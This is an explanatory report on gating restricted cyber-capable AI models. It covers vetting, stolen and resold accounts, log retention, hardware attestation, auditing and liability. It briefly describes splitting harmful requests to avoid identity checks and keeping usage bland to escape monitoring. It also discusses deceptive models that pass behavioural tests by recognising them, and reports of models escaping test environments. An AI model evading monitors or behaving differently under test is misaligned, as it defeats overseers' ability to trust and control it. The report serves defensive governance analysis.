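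The test covered the whole system, so the result can't distinguish a failure to recognise the sequence from a failure to question the buyer. The two are connected because suppliers check customers most closely when an order looks dangerous, so a buyer who hides the danger can also avoid the closer check. AI developers that ask for identification only after a classifier flags a request have the same weakness. An attacker who breaks a harmful question into harmless-looking parts may never reach the identity check. A developer that verifies people before giving them a more permissive model avoids this, at least for that model.

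### What is on record about Mythos

Several reports in 2026 described people using Anthropic's restricted models without approval, and they differ greatly in how much supports them.

The best-supported case of unauthorised access dates from April. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group from a private Discord channel had been using Claude Mythos Preview. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg's findings, reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release that month, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had detected no breach beyond that environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic confirmed the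 investigation, but the evidence that the group had the model comes from Bloomberg. Late in April, VKTR reported that Anthropic still hadn't said whether it knew how the group got in or whether it had cut them off.

Accounts of the contractor's part differ. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a worker who used their own access and then let colleagues in. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor's Keys Unlocked Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, a security vendor's blog post, refers to compromised credentials, which would suggest theft. A closer check on the contractor's staff might have helped if a worker abused real access, but not if someone stole the credentials. The group didn't get in by deceiving Anthropic about being a Glasswing partner, so Anthropic's care in choosing partners didn't address the way they got in.

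The group also reportedly asked the model only for simple jobs, such as building websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. A monitor that looks for dangerous requests would have found nothing to flag, but one that looks for unusual activity might have detected that a contractor's environment was suddenly producing websites.

In June, Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cited one unnamed person who said the White House restricted Anthropic's models partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Semafor couldn't establish which group this was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic's explanation was the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the demonstration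 it reviewed found only a few minor flaws that were already known. Anyone could have an account for Fable 5, so a jailbreak of it has nothing to do with vetting. The suspicion about China may be right, but one anonymous source isn't enough to count it as a known leak.

A third story concerned "Claude Oceanus", supposedly an unreleased successor to Mythos. Cyber Security News (2026) relayed an allegation that somebody had resold access to it through a proxy service in China within hours of its reaching vetted testers. On the present evidence this is a rumour, and VPN Central's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* found no statement from Anthropic confirming any resale or a pause in testing because of it. If true, the story would be the most damaging of the three to vetting, because an approved tester could have been the seller.

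### Stolen, pooled and relayed accounts

The evidence about ordinary Claude and ChatGPT accounts is much stronger. None of the cases below involved a restricted model, but people could steal or share an approved account in many of the same ways.

Thieves sometimes take over accounts that honest people opened. In September, Anthropic signed users out of Claude after general-purpose malware had copied login sessions from their computers. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* explains that a thief who replays a copied session is already logged in, so the service never asks for a password or a second factor. OpenAI's hardware keys protect the login, so they wouldn't stop this kind of theft unless OpenAI also tied each session to the member's device.

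According to Inc. Russia, a business news site citing TechCrunch, British AI consultant Grant De Swardt saw his Claude usage rise from 45% to 55% of his limit while everything that could have used it was switched off. Anthropic concluded that somebody had used a stolen session key to connect his account to an outside service that handled other people's requests. He noticed only because the usage total looked wrong, and he couldn't see when the service had used his account or for what. Anthropic temporarily blocked the account while it dealt with the problem, which interrupted his work for clients.

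Thieves can also get into accounts through a connected service. In late July, three researchers from Hacktron, a security company, used publicly released Claude models to attack the software behind OpenAI's community forum. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that they reached the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees, in less than three days. They were looking for flaws to report to OpenAI, but a criminal could have kept the access secret.

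Other operators open accounts to sell access to them. The identity company Okta studied Poison Claude, a service that pools accounts holding free introductory credits and charges customers 5% to 15% of Anthropic's normal price. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that a configuration error revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active. Anthropic would see requests from the pooled accounts but know nothing about the people sending them. The operator can read everything those people type.

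The largest cases are Anthropic's accusations against Chinese AI companies. Libertatea's *Anthropic acuză Alibaba că a copiat modelul său Claude*, a Romanian news report, describes a letter dated 10 June to two US senators. In it, Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had run almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanged more than 28.8 million messages with Claude in about six weeks. Alibaba didn't immediately respond. In September Anthropic accused Moonshot AI of secretly passing Moonshot customers' questions to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts, most registered in Singapore and Japan. Inc. Russia reports that Moonshot allegedly relayed about 300,000 requests in ten days. Anthropic thought one request, which sought surveillance footage from Chengdu, probably came from someone connected to the Chinese military. That person would have been using Claude without knowing it or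 applying for access.

Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter rules, so its accusations call for some caution. But the relay problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because an identity check covers only the account holder, who can give anyone else access.

| Case | Would a better check on applicants have helped? | Would better account security have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview through a contractor | Only if it had covered the contractor's own staff | Probably, by limiting what each worker could reach |
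| Alleged resale of Oceanus | Perhaps, if an approved tester was the seller | Only if the seller was a thief |
| Stolen Claude sessions | No, the customers were genuine | Yes |
| OpenAI accounts reached through the forum | No, the customers were genuine | Yes, including security at the forum's software supplier |
| Poison Claude's pooled accounts | Partly, since each account would need a real person's documents | No, the operator ran the accounts on purpose |
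| Moonshot's alleged relay | Partly, by making 5,380 accounts expensive to open | No, for the same reason |

Two of the six cases did not involve vetting applicants, and in the others a better check would have helped only partly or under certain conditions. The cases aren't representative, since reporters hear about stolen accounts more easily than about approved customers who quietly misuse a model. They do show that a developer could make its application form much stricter and still have most of these problems.

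### How much a check can carry alone

Stricter identity checks can also push people towards the resellers. Anthropic has added biometric checks for some users and blocks unsupported regions, including mainland China. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* reports that researchers and developers argue these measures have fed a market built to get round them. One forum user claimed to have seen Claude Opus on sale there at about 93% below the official price. Many buyers are probably ordinary programmers who can't pay Anthropic with a Chinese bank card. But once they go through a reseller, Anthropic can no longer tell who they are, and a malicious customer can hide among them. If people who can't pass a check have no legitimate way to get access, the check may therefore leave a developer knowing less about its users than before.

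Checking users still does things that monitoring can't. It discourages people who are unwilling to attach their name to a request, probably including many casual criminals. It makes a ban harder to escape, because a new passport is much harder to get than a new email address, and so it reduces the repeated attempts in the invented example. It also lets the developer compare what users do with what they were approved to do. A request to attack a water company's control system is much more informative coming from a firm approved to test a hospital's website than from an anonymous account.

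Monitoring provides evidence about users' purpose, the claim that documents support least. In the invented row with 11 hostile users, ten of them thieves, perfect vetting would still leave the ten thieves. The original vetting, combined with monitoring that catches eight in ten hostile users, would leave about two. This count overstates the benefit of monitoring, because a developer may notice a hostile user only after the model has written an exploit. Vetting acts before any harm, so each method covers part of what the other misses.

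Even the combination has limits against the most capable opponents. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing a model in use and found that 15 already exist commercially in some form, but they are ready only for users of low to medium capability and companies that cooperate. None was adequate against a company running the model with a state's resources. An intelligence service can supply a real person who has a genuine job at a real firm, and tell that person to behave well until it needs the account.

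Verification can reasonably be the main safeguard for work such as malware analysis, where a wrongly approved user gains little that public tools don't already offer. For tiers where the model writes exploits, it should be one of several conditions, alongside sessions tied to the user's device, approval limited to named systems, and monitoring to check that the work matches the user's application. A developer whose only safeguard is a passport scan would be wise not to offer those tiers.

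## Can use be audited without exposing users' work?

Monitoring can catch an approved user who strays from the approved work only if someone records what the user does. A security tester's record contains flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet and code that exploits them. Anyone who stole it could skip the hardest part of an attack. Recipients therefore have good reason to keep these records from the gatekeepers who want them for monitoring.

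### What an access log has to contain

Suppose a hospital finds malicious code on its patient records server. An investigator from outside both the hospital and the AI developer wants to know whether an approved user wrote it with a restricted model. The access log would need six kinds of entry.

| Entry | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|
| Identity | Which person, at which organisation, held the account |
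| Model version | Which model answered, and which safeguards were on |
| Time | Whether the request came before the break-in |
| Request | What the user asked for, and against which system |
| Answer | Whether the model's code matches the code on the server |
| Tool actions | Whether the model only wrote the code or also ran it |

Records of who used a model, which version and when reveal little about users' work, and developers need most of this information for billing anyway. They might show that a tester used Mythos heavily on the night of a break-in, but a deadline could also explain heavy use. To determine whether the tester used Mythos in the break-in, an investigator needs the requests, answers and tool actions, which contain the sensitive material.

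Developers already collect much of this. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all trace requests to authenticated accounts. By default, OpenAI's logs can include prompts, responses and classifier results, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days unless the law or a risk of harm justifies longer. If a hospital noticed the break-in after six weeks, the logs would probably have been deleted.

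The investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. One standard protection uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. For each new record rᵢ, the log's keeper computes a fingerprint hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Each fingerprint depends on all the earlier records, so a keeper who regularly gives the latest fingerprint to an outsider can't quietly change an old record. This doesn't reveal requests that the keeper never recorded.

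Banks, hospitals and law firms have further reasons to resist audits. Many must follow rules on who may read privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and stored records can end up in court. In its copyright dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

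### The retention dispute of 2026

The dispute began in June with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated attackers spread a job over many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each exchange and immediately deletes it can miss the pattern. One account might ask how a type of pump controller handles logins, while another asks for a fast way to test passwords. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that this is an argument for storing data for some time, but that Anthropic never argued for 30 days specifically.

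Anthropic had written that its 30-day retention policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Under zero data retention, a provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. Anthropic said it wouldn't apply the 30-day rule to its latest Opus model, but according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, enterprise customers still disliked the rule.

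They objected less to monitoring than to Anthropic doing it. Banks already monitor their own staff for insider abuse. But a bank that lets Anthropic store its data has to notify its clients, rewrite contracts and audit another supplier, and may not be allowed to let Anthropic's employees read flagged conversations.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The records stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Customers can choose to share the content when appealing a penalty.

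The promise has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which American law requires it to report. It also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. That power seems sensible, but a bank that relies on zero retention has to plan for losing it.

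In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He thought OpenAI's design was feasible but hard to verify, and warned that it doesn't give a company a forensic record of what happened.

Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, after working on it with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers got zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. By Anthropic's own argument, this meant that for nearly three months it was less able to detect the most sophisticated misuse. Either the company judged these customers low-risk, or it cared more about keeping them than its June position implied, or both.

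An early version of EFS became available on 23 November. Customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but can store them in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If the software finds a problem, the customer gets an alert with details of the transcripts concerned. Anthropic also gets an alert, but can't open the data behind it.

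| | Anthropic's rule from June | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | Anthropic | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer, for 30 days |
| What the developer can see | Prompts and responses | The category and severity of an alert | An alert without the related data |
| What the customer can see | Whatever it kept itself | Full alerts and its own records | Alerts and its own records |
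| Who investigates | Anthropic's staff | The customer, though OpenAI decides on penalties | The customer's staff |
| Whose permission an auditor needs to read the records | Anthropic's | The customer's | The customer's |

These options are for businesses. In September, Pragya reported in *Anthropic data retention policy changed* that the June rule still applied to non-enterprise users of the Mythos-class models. A bank can therefore keep its own records, while a freelance bug hunter has to leave them with Anthropic. Customers that keep their own records need staff to read the alerts, which is easier for Wells Fargo than for a rural hospital.

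### When the customer is the suspect

Customer-held records work best against a thief who has stolen an honest company's login. The company wants to catch the thief, and its staff know which requests look strange. The records work much less well when the customer is a front company, because the software sends its detailed findings to the culprit. The developer receives only an alert without those details and has to decide whether that is enough to close a paying customer's account.

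Anthropic's scans look for attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities, but firms with Red Team Access are approved to do that work. An alert that one of them is writing exploits is therefore not useful. If the scanning software had the list of approved targets, it could flag attacks on anything else without showing Anthropic the exploit.

It is also unclear how well scans of separate customers' records can catch an attacker who uses stolen accounts at two companies. Anthropic's original argument for retention depended on comparing activity across accounts. If each scan covers only one customer's records, Anthropic may have to link the two intrusions using only the alerts.

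An outside auditor invited by the customer could read everything in these records but would still need to know that they were complete. The developer could help by keeping a fingerprint of each record while the customer keeps the record. The auditor would recompute the fingerprints, and any edited or missing record would cause a mismatch. Each fingerprint should include a random value. Otherwise the developer could guess a short request by trying likely phrases until one matched. The auditor could also compare the number of records with the developer's billing data, which reveals even less.

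### Proving which program ran

A bank may have the keys to its own records and still wonder what the developer's software does when it opens them. Attestation addresses this by using secured hardware to prove which program is running. In outline, it works like this:

1. The chip's maker builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. When a server starts, the chip sets aside an enclave, an area of memory that the server's owner can't read, and computes a fingerprint of the software inside.
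3. The chip signs the fingerprint. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one that the developer has published.
4. The developer's systems check the enclave too, and only then release the key that decrypts the model's weights. In the design that Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes, decryption happens only inside the enclave, so the weights stay hidden from whoever runs the server.
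5. The customer sends an encrypted request that only the enclave can open.

Large models run on graphics chips, so the protection has to cover those as well. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype, combines Intel's secured processors with Nvidia's H100 graphics chips. On a small model, Llama 3 8B, OpenPcc's own steps added less than 10% to the time the graphics chip needs to compute an answer. That excludes the slowdown from the secured hardware itself, and the overhead could be different for a frontier model spread over many chips.

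OpenAI began testing a feature called Private Inference with a small group of customers on 25 November. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), it isolates customer data while the model is running and uses controls that can be verified.

Attestation shifts trust but doesn't remove it. The LessWrong essay lists the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system among the parties that users still have to trust. The abuse-monitoring system matters most for selective access. If a developer can't see requests, its classifiers and misuse scans have to run inside the enclave too, and attestation proves that a scan ran but not that it catches attackers. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, counts appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. A user who appeals a wrongful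 block, for instance, may have to reveal the request that the system was built to hide.

### Fingerprints and proofs

A developer can publish a fingerprint of a model's weights without publishing the weights. An auditor can then use attestation to check that the model serving customers is the one a testing body examined earlier. The fingerprint proves little on its own, because a dishonest operator could make the server report any fingerprint.

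The auditor also needs to identify more than the weights. A fingerprint of the weights might not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, for example, because only their safeguards differ. The developer would have to publish fingerprints for the classifiers and settings as well, and issue new ones with every update.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment C, a value that ties it to one set of weights W without revealing them. With each answer y to a request x, it then supplies a proof of this statement:

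*I know weights W such that C = Commit(W) and y = f(W, x).*

Here f is the model's computation. The auditor can check the proof without seeing W, and some designs hide x too. In the hospital case, such a proof could establish that Mythos wrote the code on the server, but not who had asked for it or whether they had permission, so the investigator would still need the identity records.

Researchers have produced these proofs for small models, but Ansari reports that for frontier models the delay and computing costs are orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable. Proving only selected parts of a computation lowers the costs, as does combining proofs with secured hardware, but neither makes the method practical yet.

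The table gives Ansari's readiness ratings for the methods that bear on auditing.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity and request logs | Who asked, when and for what | Works now | The auditor has to trust whoever keeps the log |
| Signed reasoning and tool calls | That nobody altered a model's steps before returning them to the provider | Works now at Anthropic and Google | Outsiders can't verify the signatures |
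| Attested hardware | That a stated program ran | Two to three years | Developers have to build it into their products |
| A certificate for each answer | Which input, weights and hardware setup produced it | Five to ten years | No vendor offers one |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a committed model produced the answer | Five to ten years | Far too expensive for frontier models |

Ansari assigned the ratings alone, then had a second person rate seven of the 20 mechanisms independently. They agreed on five. One of the two disagreements was over signed tool calls, which the second rater judged more cautiously, so Ansari's "works now" rating may be generous. Ansari's rating for attested hardware is based on documents saved in May, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described such a service. OpenAI's test suggests that the estimate of two to three years may be too long.

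### What tests of a model can establish

These techniques can all show which model ran, but a regulator also wants to know whether that model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that testing a model's behaviour can't verify some of the claims that new laws and guidelines rely on, such as that a model has no hidden objectives or that its catastrophic abilities stay within bounds.

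Their central argument is about evidence. Let T be a clean test record. An auditor who sees T should update as follows:

odds of a hidden objective after T = odds before T × P(T | hidden objective) / P(T | no hidden objective)

If a deceptive model always recognises tests and behaves well during them, it is as likely to pass as an honest one, so the auditor learns nothing, however many tests it passes. Imperfect deception can be detected, and ten thousand independent tests would almost certainly expose a model that slips once in a thousand. But the auditor doesn't know how often a deceptive model would slip, and so doesn't know how much evidence the passes provide.

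Seth and Sankarapu compiled 21 governance instruments, including 17 from at least 13 jurisdictions that came after their 2019 baseline. For each one, they compared the depth of access needed for its evidence with the depth that independent testers can routinely get. They examined seven cases closely, and testers lacked enough access for every claim in all seven. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework came closest. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did worst, because its claims about catastrophic risk require access that nobody provides at scale. The coding involves judgement, but the overall result held when they recoded the disputed cases. They measured available access by the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025, so better access since then would narrow the gap.

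Seth and Sankarapu think evidence from inside the model could help. In one experiment they cite, probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At that rate, a million honest answers would produce 10,000 false alarms. They concede that such methods aren't mature enough to close the gap alone. They want laws to limit the weight given to behavioural tests, and want developers to let outside testers run probes and compare models before and after training.

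If Mythos writes a working exploit in a test, that proves it can, which is enough to justify restricting access to it. It is much harder to show that Fable's safeguards will stop every attacker, because however many jailbreak attempts fail, another could succeed.

### How much access an auditor needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether auditors need to see everything. They trained probes to carry out three audits, varying access (how far into the model a probe could reach), data (how many queries it could make) and compute (how large it was). They scored each combination of these resources by the best result any of their probes reached with it. Combinations with the same score form a curve. When a curve runs from high access and little data to low access and plenty of data, an auditor can trade access for data, or the reverse.

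| Audit | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating whether a model treats two groups differently | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and larger probes, more than deeper access |
| Detecting whether a developer swapped in the answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Deep access, especially to the model's early layers |
| Detecting lies | Four language models, from 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first step into the hidden layers, with modest gains from queries and probe size |

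There is no fixed amount of access that every audit needs. For kinds of lies that weren't in the probe's training data, deeper access sometimes didn't help, but enlarging the probe still did. Two of the three audits used tiny classifiers, and other methods might do better with the same resources, so regulators shouldn't adopt these results as minimum requirements. The results can still help an auditor negotiate. A company that refuses to reveal a model's internals could offer more queries instead, which would be a fair exchange in a fairness audit but a poor one when the auditor suspects the company of swapping answers. Attested hardware might eventually detect swapped answers better than a probe, since it could show directly which computation ran.

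The audit that followed the Hugging Face break-in shows how little authority an outside auditor can have. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A better probe wouldn't have removed any of these restrictions.

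### Who audits the gatekeeper?

People use "audit" for examining what recipients do, how gatekeepers decide, or how a model behaves. Most schemes do only one of these.

| Scheme | Recipients' use | Gatekeeper's decisions on applicants | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing and EFS | Yes, by automated scans | No | No |
| Testing before release by Britain's AISI | No | No | Yes |
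| The outside Hugging Face investigation | No | No | Yes, within the agreed questions |
| Attested hardware | No | No | Only which version ran |

The proposed independent verification organisations would come closer to the middle column, but they wouldn't review individual refusals either. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore monitor a tester in Nairobi closely, while no outside body checks whether the companies treat Kenyan applicants fairly.

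An auditor of gatekeepers would need a different log from the one in the hospital case. For each application, the log would record the evidence submitted, the rule applied, the decision, the time taken and whether the applicant competes with the developer. The auditor could review a random sample of these records and also arrange test applications, much as researchers posed as customers of company-formation firms. Suppose the auditor recruited 100 pairs of equally qualified, real security firms, with one firm in each pair from Europe and the other from Africa, and had them all apply for the same tier. If the developer refused 30 of the African firms and 10 of the European ones, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The developer might still have a good reason, such as a government's power to seize a firm's accounts, but it would have to give that reason to the auditor.

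The privacy objection is weakest for audits of applications, which contain identity documents and perhaps a redacted report, but none of the exploits or patient records that make use logs sensitive. Auditors don't need to wait for zero-knowledge proofs to review applications. Developers could start by publishing refusal rates and waiting times for each tier, broken down by country and type of applicant.

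## Who answers for misuse, and who can appeal a refusal?

An auditor reviewing a developer's records might find that the developer gave a dangerous user access or refused an honest one. Someone must also have a duty to correct the mistake, because finding it doesn't compensate anyone the dangerous user harmed or give the honest applicant access.

### One attack and four possible defendants

Suppose an American security firm with 40 staff has approval for an AI model tier that can write exploits. One of its testers, who is in debt, uses the firm's account to break into a freight company that isn't a client, then sells the access to a ransomware gang. The freight company can't ship anything for nine days and loses $4 million. The tester logged in with his own hardware key, and the access log contains all his requests.

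The attacker's legal position is the simplest. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes break-ins a federal crime and lets victims sue, even if a model wrote the exploit, but he can't pay $4 million in damages.

The firm's liability is less clear. American employers are generally liable for what their staff do in the course of their work, but courts often exclude crimes committed for private gain. The freight company would probably have to show that the firm itself was careless, for example by keeping him on the exploit team after catching him selling client data. A firm with good controls might owe nothing. Suppose this firm is found liable and can raise $1.6 million from its insurance and savings.

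The freight company would then seek compensation from the developer, which has far more money. The company would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, and that breaching this duty caused the loss. Courts are usually reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime. They make an exception for negligent entrustment, where someone gives a dangerous thing to a person they should know is unfit to have it, for example by lending a car to a drunk driver. A developer that checked the firm properly and saw nothing odd afterwards would have a good defence, but one that ignored three alerts about the tester would not if courts accept the comparison between a model and a car.

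A lot would therefore depend on what the developer knew. Where customers keep their own records, the developer would know less, and the freight company would have less evidence against it. Customers asked for these arrangements to protect their privacy, so there's no reason to think the developers designed them to avoid liability. Still, the security firm, which is also a defendant, would hold the best evidence.

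Finally, if officials approve the list of customers, as they did for GPT‑5.6 Sol, their approval might weaken a victim's claim against the developer without giving the victim anyone else to sue. The developer could point to the approval as a sign that it had taken care. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some lawsuits over the carelessness of federal employees, but not over their discretionary policy judgements, and choosing who may have a sensitive model would probably count as one.

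### What recipients agree to

Contracts can change who ends up paying. OpenAI prints its Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, the contract for business customers, on the programme's application form. A customer that signs it makes these promises:

- The information in its application is true, and it will report any material change. A false answer, or a failure to update an old one, is a material breach of the contract.
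- Only its own staff will use the access, and only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work.
- It won't share its logins, or sell the capabilities to anyone else, without OpenAI's written consent.
- It will tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone has misused the access.
- It is responsible for everything that happens on its approved accounts.

OpenAI keeps the right to take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or its business. It can suspend a customer without a refund, ask for more documents or add conditions. The addendum includes no way to appeal these decisions.

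The customer must also cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties, including legal fees, when someone uses the approved accounts in breach of the addendum. The limits on customer liability in OpenAI's ordinary agreement don't apply here.

If OpenAI were the developer in the freight case, the firm would have to cover OpenAI's costs even if it had supervised the tester well. A court probably wouldn't hold the firm to so strict a standard if the freight company sued. The freight company isn't a party to the contract, so the indemnity doesn't directly help it. The indemnity has no cap, but the firm can pay only what it has, and after paying the freight company its $1.6 million it couldn't pay OpenAI.

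Public bodies present a further gap, because some can't legally agree to an indemnity and OpenAI exempts them. Its separate terms for government access limit users to defensive work on an approved mission, environment or piece of protected infrastructure. If a rogue employee of an exempt agency did what the tester did, OpenAI might have nobody to pass the cost to.

Anthropic publishes less about its terms. Its *Service Specific Terms* let it suspend or end a customer's access to a verification programme "with notice, if any, as specified in the applicable program terms". Customers see those additional terms before they get access, but an outsider reading the general page can't tell whether Anthropic demands an indemnity as broad as OpenAI's. The general commercial terms do suggest a similar approach. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, lists a clause under which customers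 bear third-party claims connected with their inputs or policy violations. It also quotes a clause in which Anthropic disclaims liability for any loss that a suspension causes.

Anthropic ties its approvals to the work the applicant described. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one recipient made public in September, the company reserves the right to narrow or revoke access if the account's activity falls outside those uses. Each approval covers a single organisation account, so a team with two accounts has to apply twice. A firm that wants to run Claude on its clients' systems must also name a company officer who signs off on its security commitments. This is a simple way to make the firm take those commitments seriously, because the officer can't later claim ignorance of them.

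Some customers reach Claude through another company's software, but this does not make that company responsible. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reports that, according to the documentation for Cursor, a programming tool, any agreement for the verification programme is only between the customer and Anthropic, and Cursor takes on none of Anthropic's obligations.

Making recipients answer for their own accounts makes sense, since the security firm could supervise its tester and OpenAI couldn't. The terms on suspension are harder to justify, because a developer that wrongly suspends a firm in the middle of a client's job loses some subscription income, while the firm may lose the client.

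### Programmes that leave liability out

Many access programmes for academics don't mention liability. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) collected the public documents, as of 19 September, of 15 routes by which researchers can get AI models, credits or computing power. Ten met the study's conditions, which included public terms and a current or future application round, and AI companies ran six of those ten. Two AI-assisted passes then answered the same ten questions about each programme, neither with access to the other's answers.

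One pass found nothing about who was liable in five of the ten programmes, and the other found nothing in seven. They differed mainly over whether a duty to manage accounts counts as liability. Their agreement on this question was weak (0.355, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so the data support only a range of five to seven programmes.

The two passes found the same assignment of liability in only one programme, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, where both coded responsibility as shared. It is also the programme in the sample most like the cyber tiers, since the others mostly hand out credits, seats or computing time. Developers may spell out responsibility where they worry about misuse and leave it vague elsewhere, but a single programme can't establish that.

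The sample is small and mostly American, and Lavinda, who has access through one of the ten programmes, notes that privately negotiated terms may differ from public ones. Nine of the ten stated a condition for applying, but the documents were much less clear about what happened afterwards. Six didn't say how long access lasted, so a professor wouldn't know how long they would be responsible for students they had added.

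### The Accord and the state audit laws

None of these contracts requires a developer to choose its recipients carefully. The newest public US commitment on AI safety is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models in training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an independent external auditor, and has an independent committee of its board oversee the other three layers.

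The Accord is voluntary. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it creates no penalties, gives no agency the job of supervising it, and sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test. On 3 December officials and the companies added dates, as CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting controls in place |
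| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim for the board committee to have met |

The dates are close enough that outsiders can soon check whether companies have met them, which is more than most voluntary pledges allow. But the commitments concern how models behave. The White House described controls meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits the summer's events, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects it with reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that models got out of their test environments. In the freight case, by contrast, the model did exactly what an approved user asked. An auditor could still examine customer checks if a company counted them among its cybersecurity controls, but the Accord doesn't require companies to count them.

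The states have gone further on auditing. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires safety audits of developers and that California enacted laws in October creating a process to validate AI auditors. They do not describe either state's laws as regulating which customers a developer admits. The federal FRONTIER Act would license auditors of developers, but it would not regulate customer access either.

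OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress for something similar at national level, with yearly independent audits of how large developers carry out their own safety frameworks, and with liability rules that contain no "blanket safe harbors" for severe harm. That is a useful concession from a company whose contracts pass as much of the cost as possible to customers. Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that OpenAI leaves liability as "a single principle" for lawmakers to make usable. Khan also points out that OpenAI never defines "severe risk" and that the audits would test a company against a framework it had written itself. The freight company's $4 million probably wouldn't count as severe, since it is far below the $1 billion in damage that the FRONTIER Act uses as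 a threshold.

All of these audits also look only for customers who were wrongly admitted, so a developer that rejected everyone would get an excellent result. An auditor who reviewed customer checks as a safety control might criticise a developer for admitting the tester's firm, but would have no reason to criticise it for rejecting 200 honest firms.

### What a refused applicant can do

Company terms give refused applicants very little recourse. OpenAI neither explains refusals nor reviews them, and Anthropic's programme page doesn't offer a way to appeal.

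A person can contest the refusal of one prompt more easily than the refusal of their whole application, though losing the application does much more damage. Anthropic's approval email directs admitted users to a form for reporting wrongly blocked requests, and Anthropic staff review the specific block. Anthropic also said in June that flagged requests sent through its API would return a reason, according to Fortune (2026).

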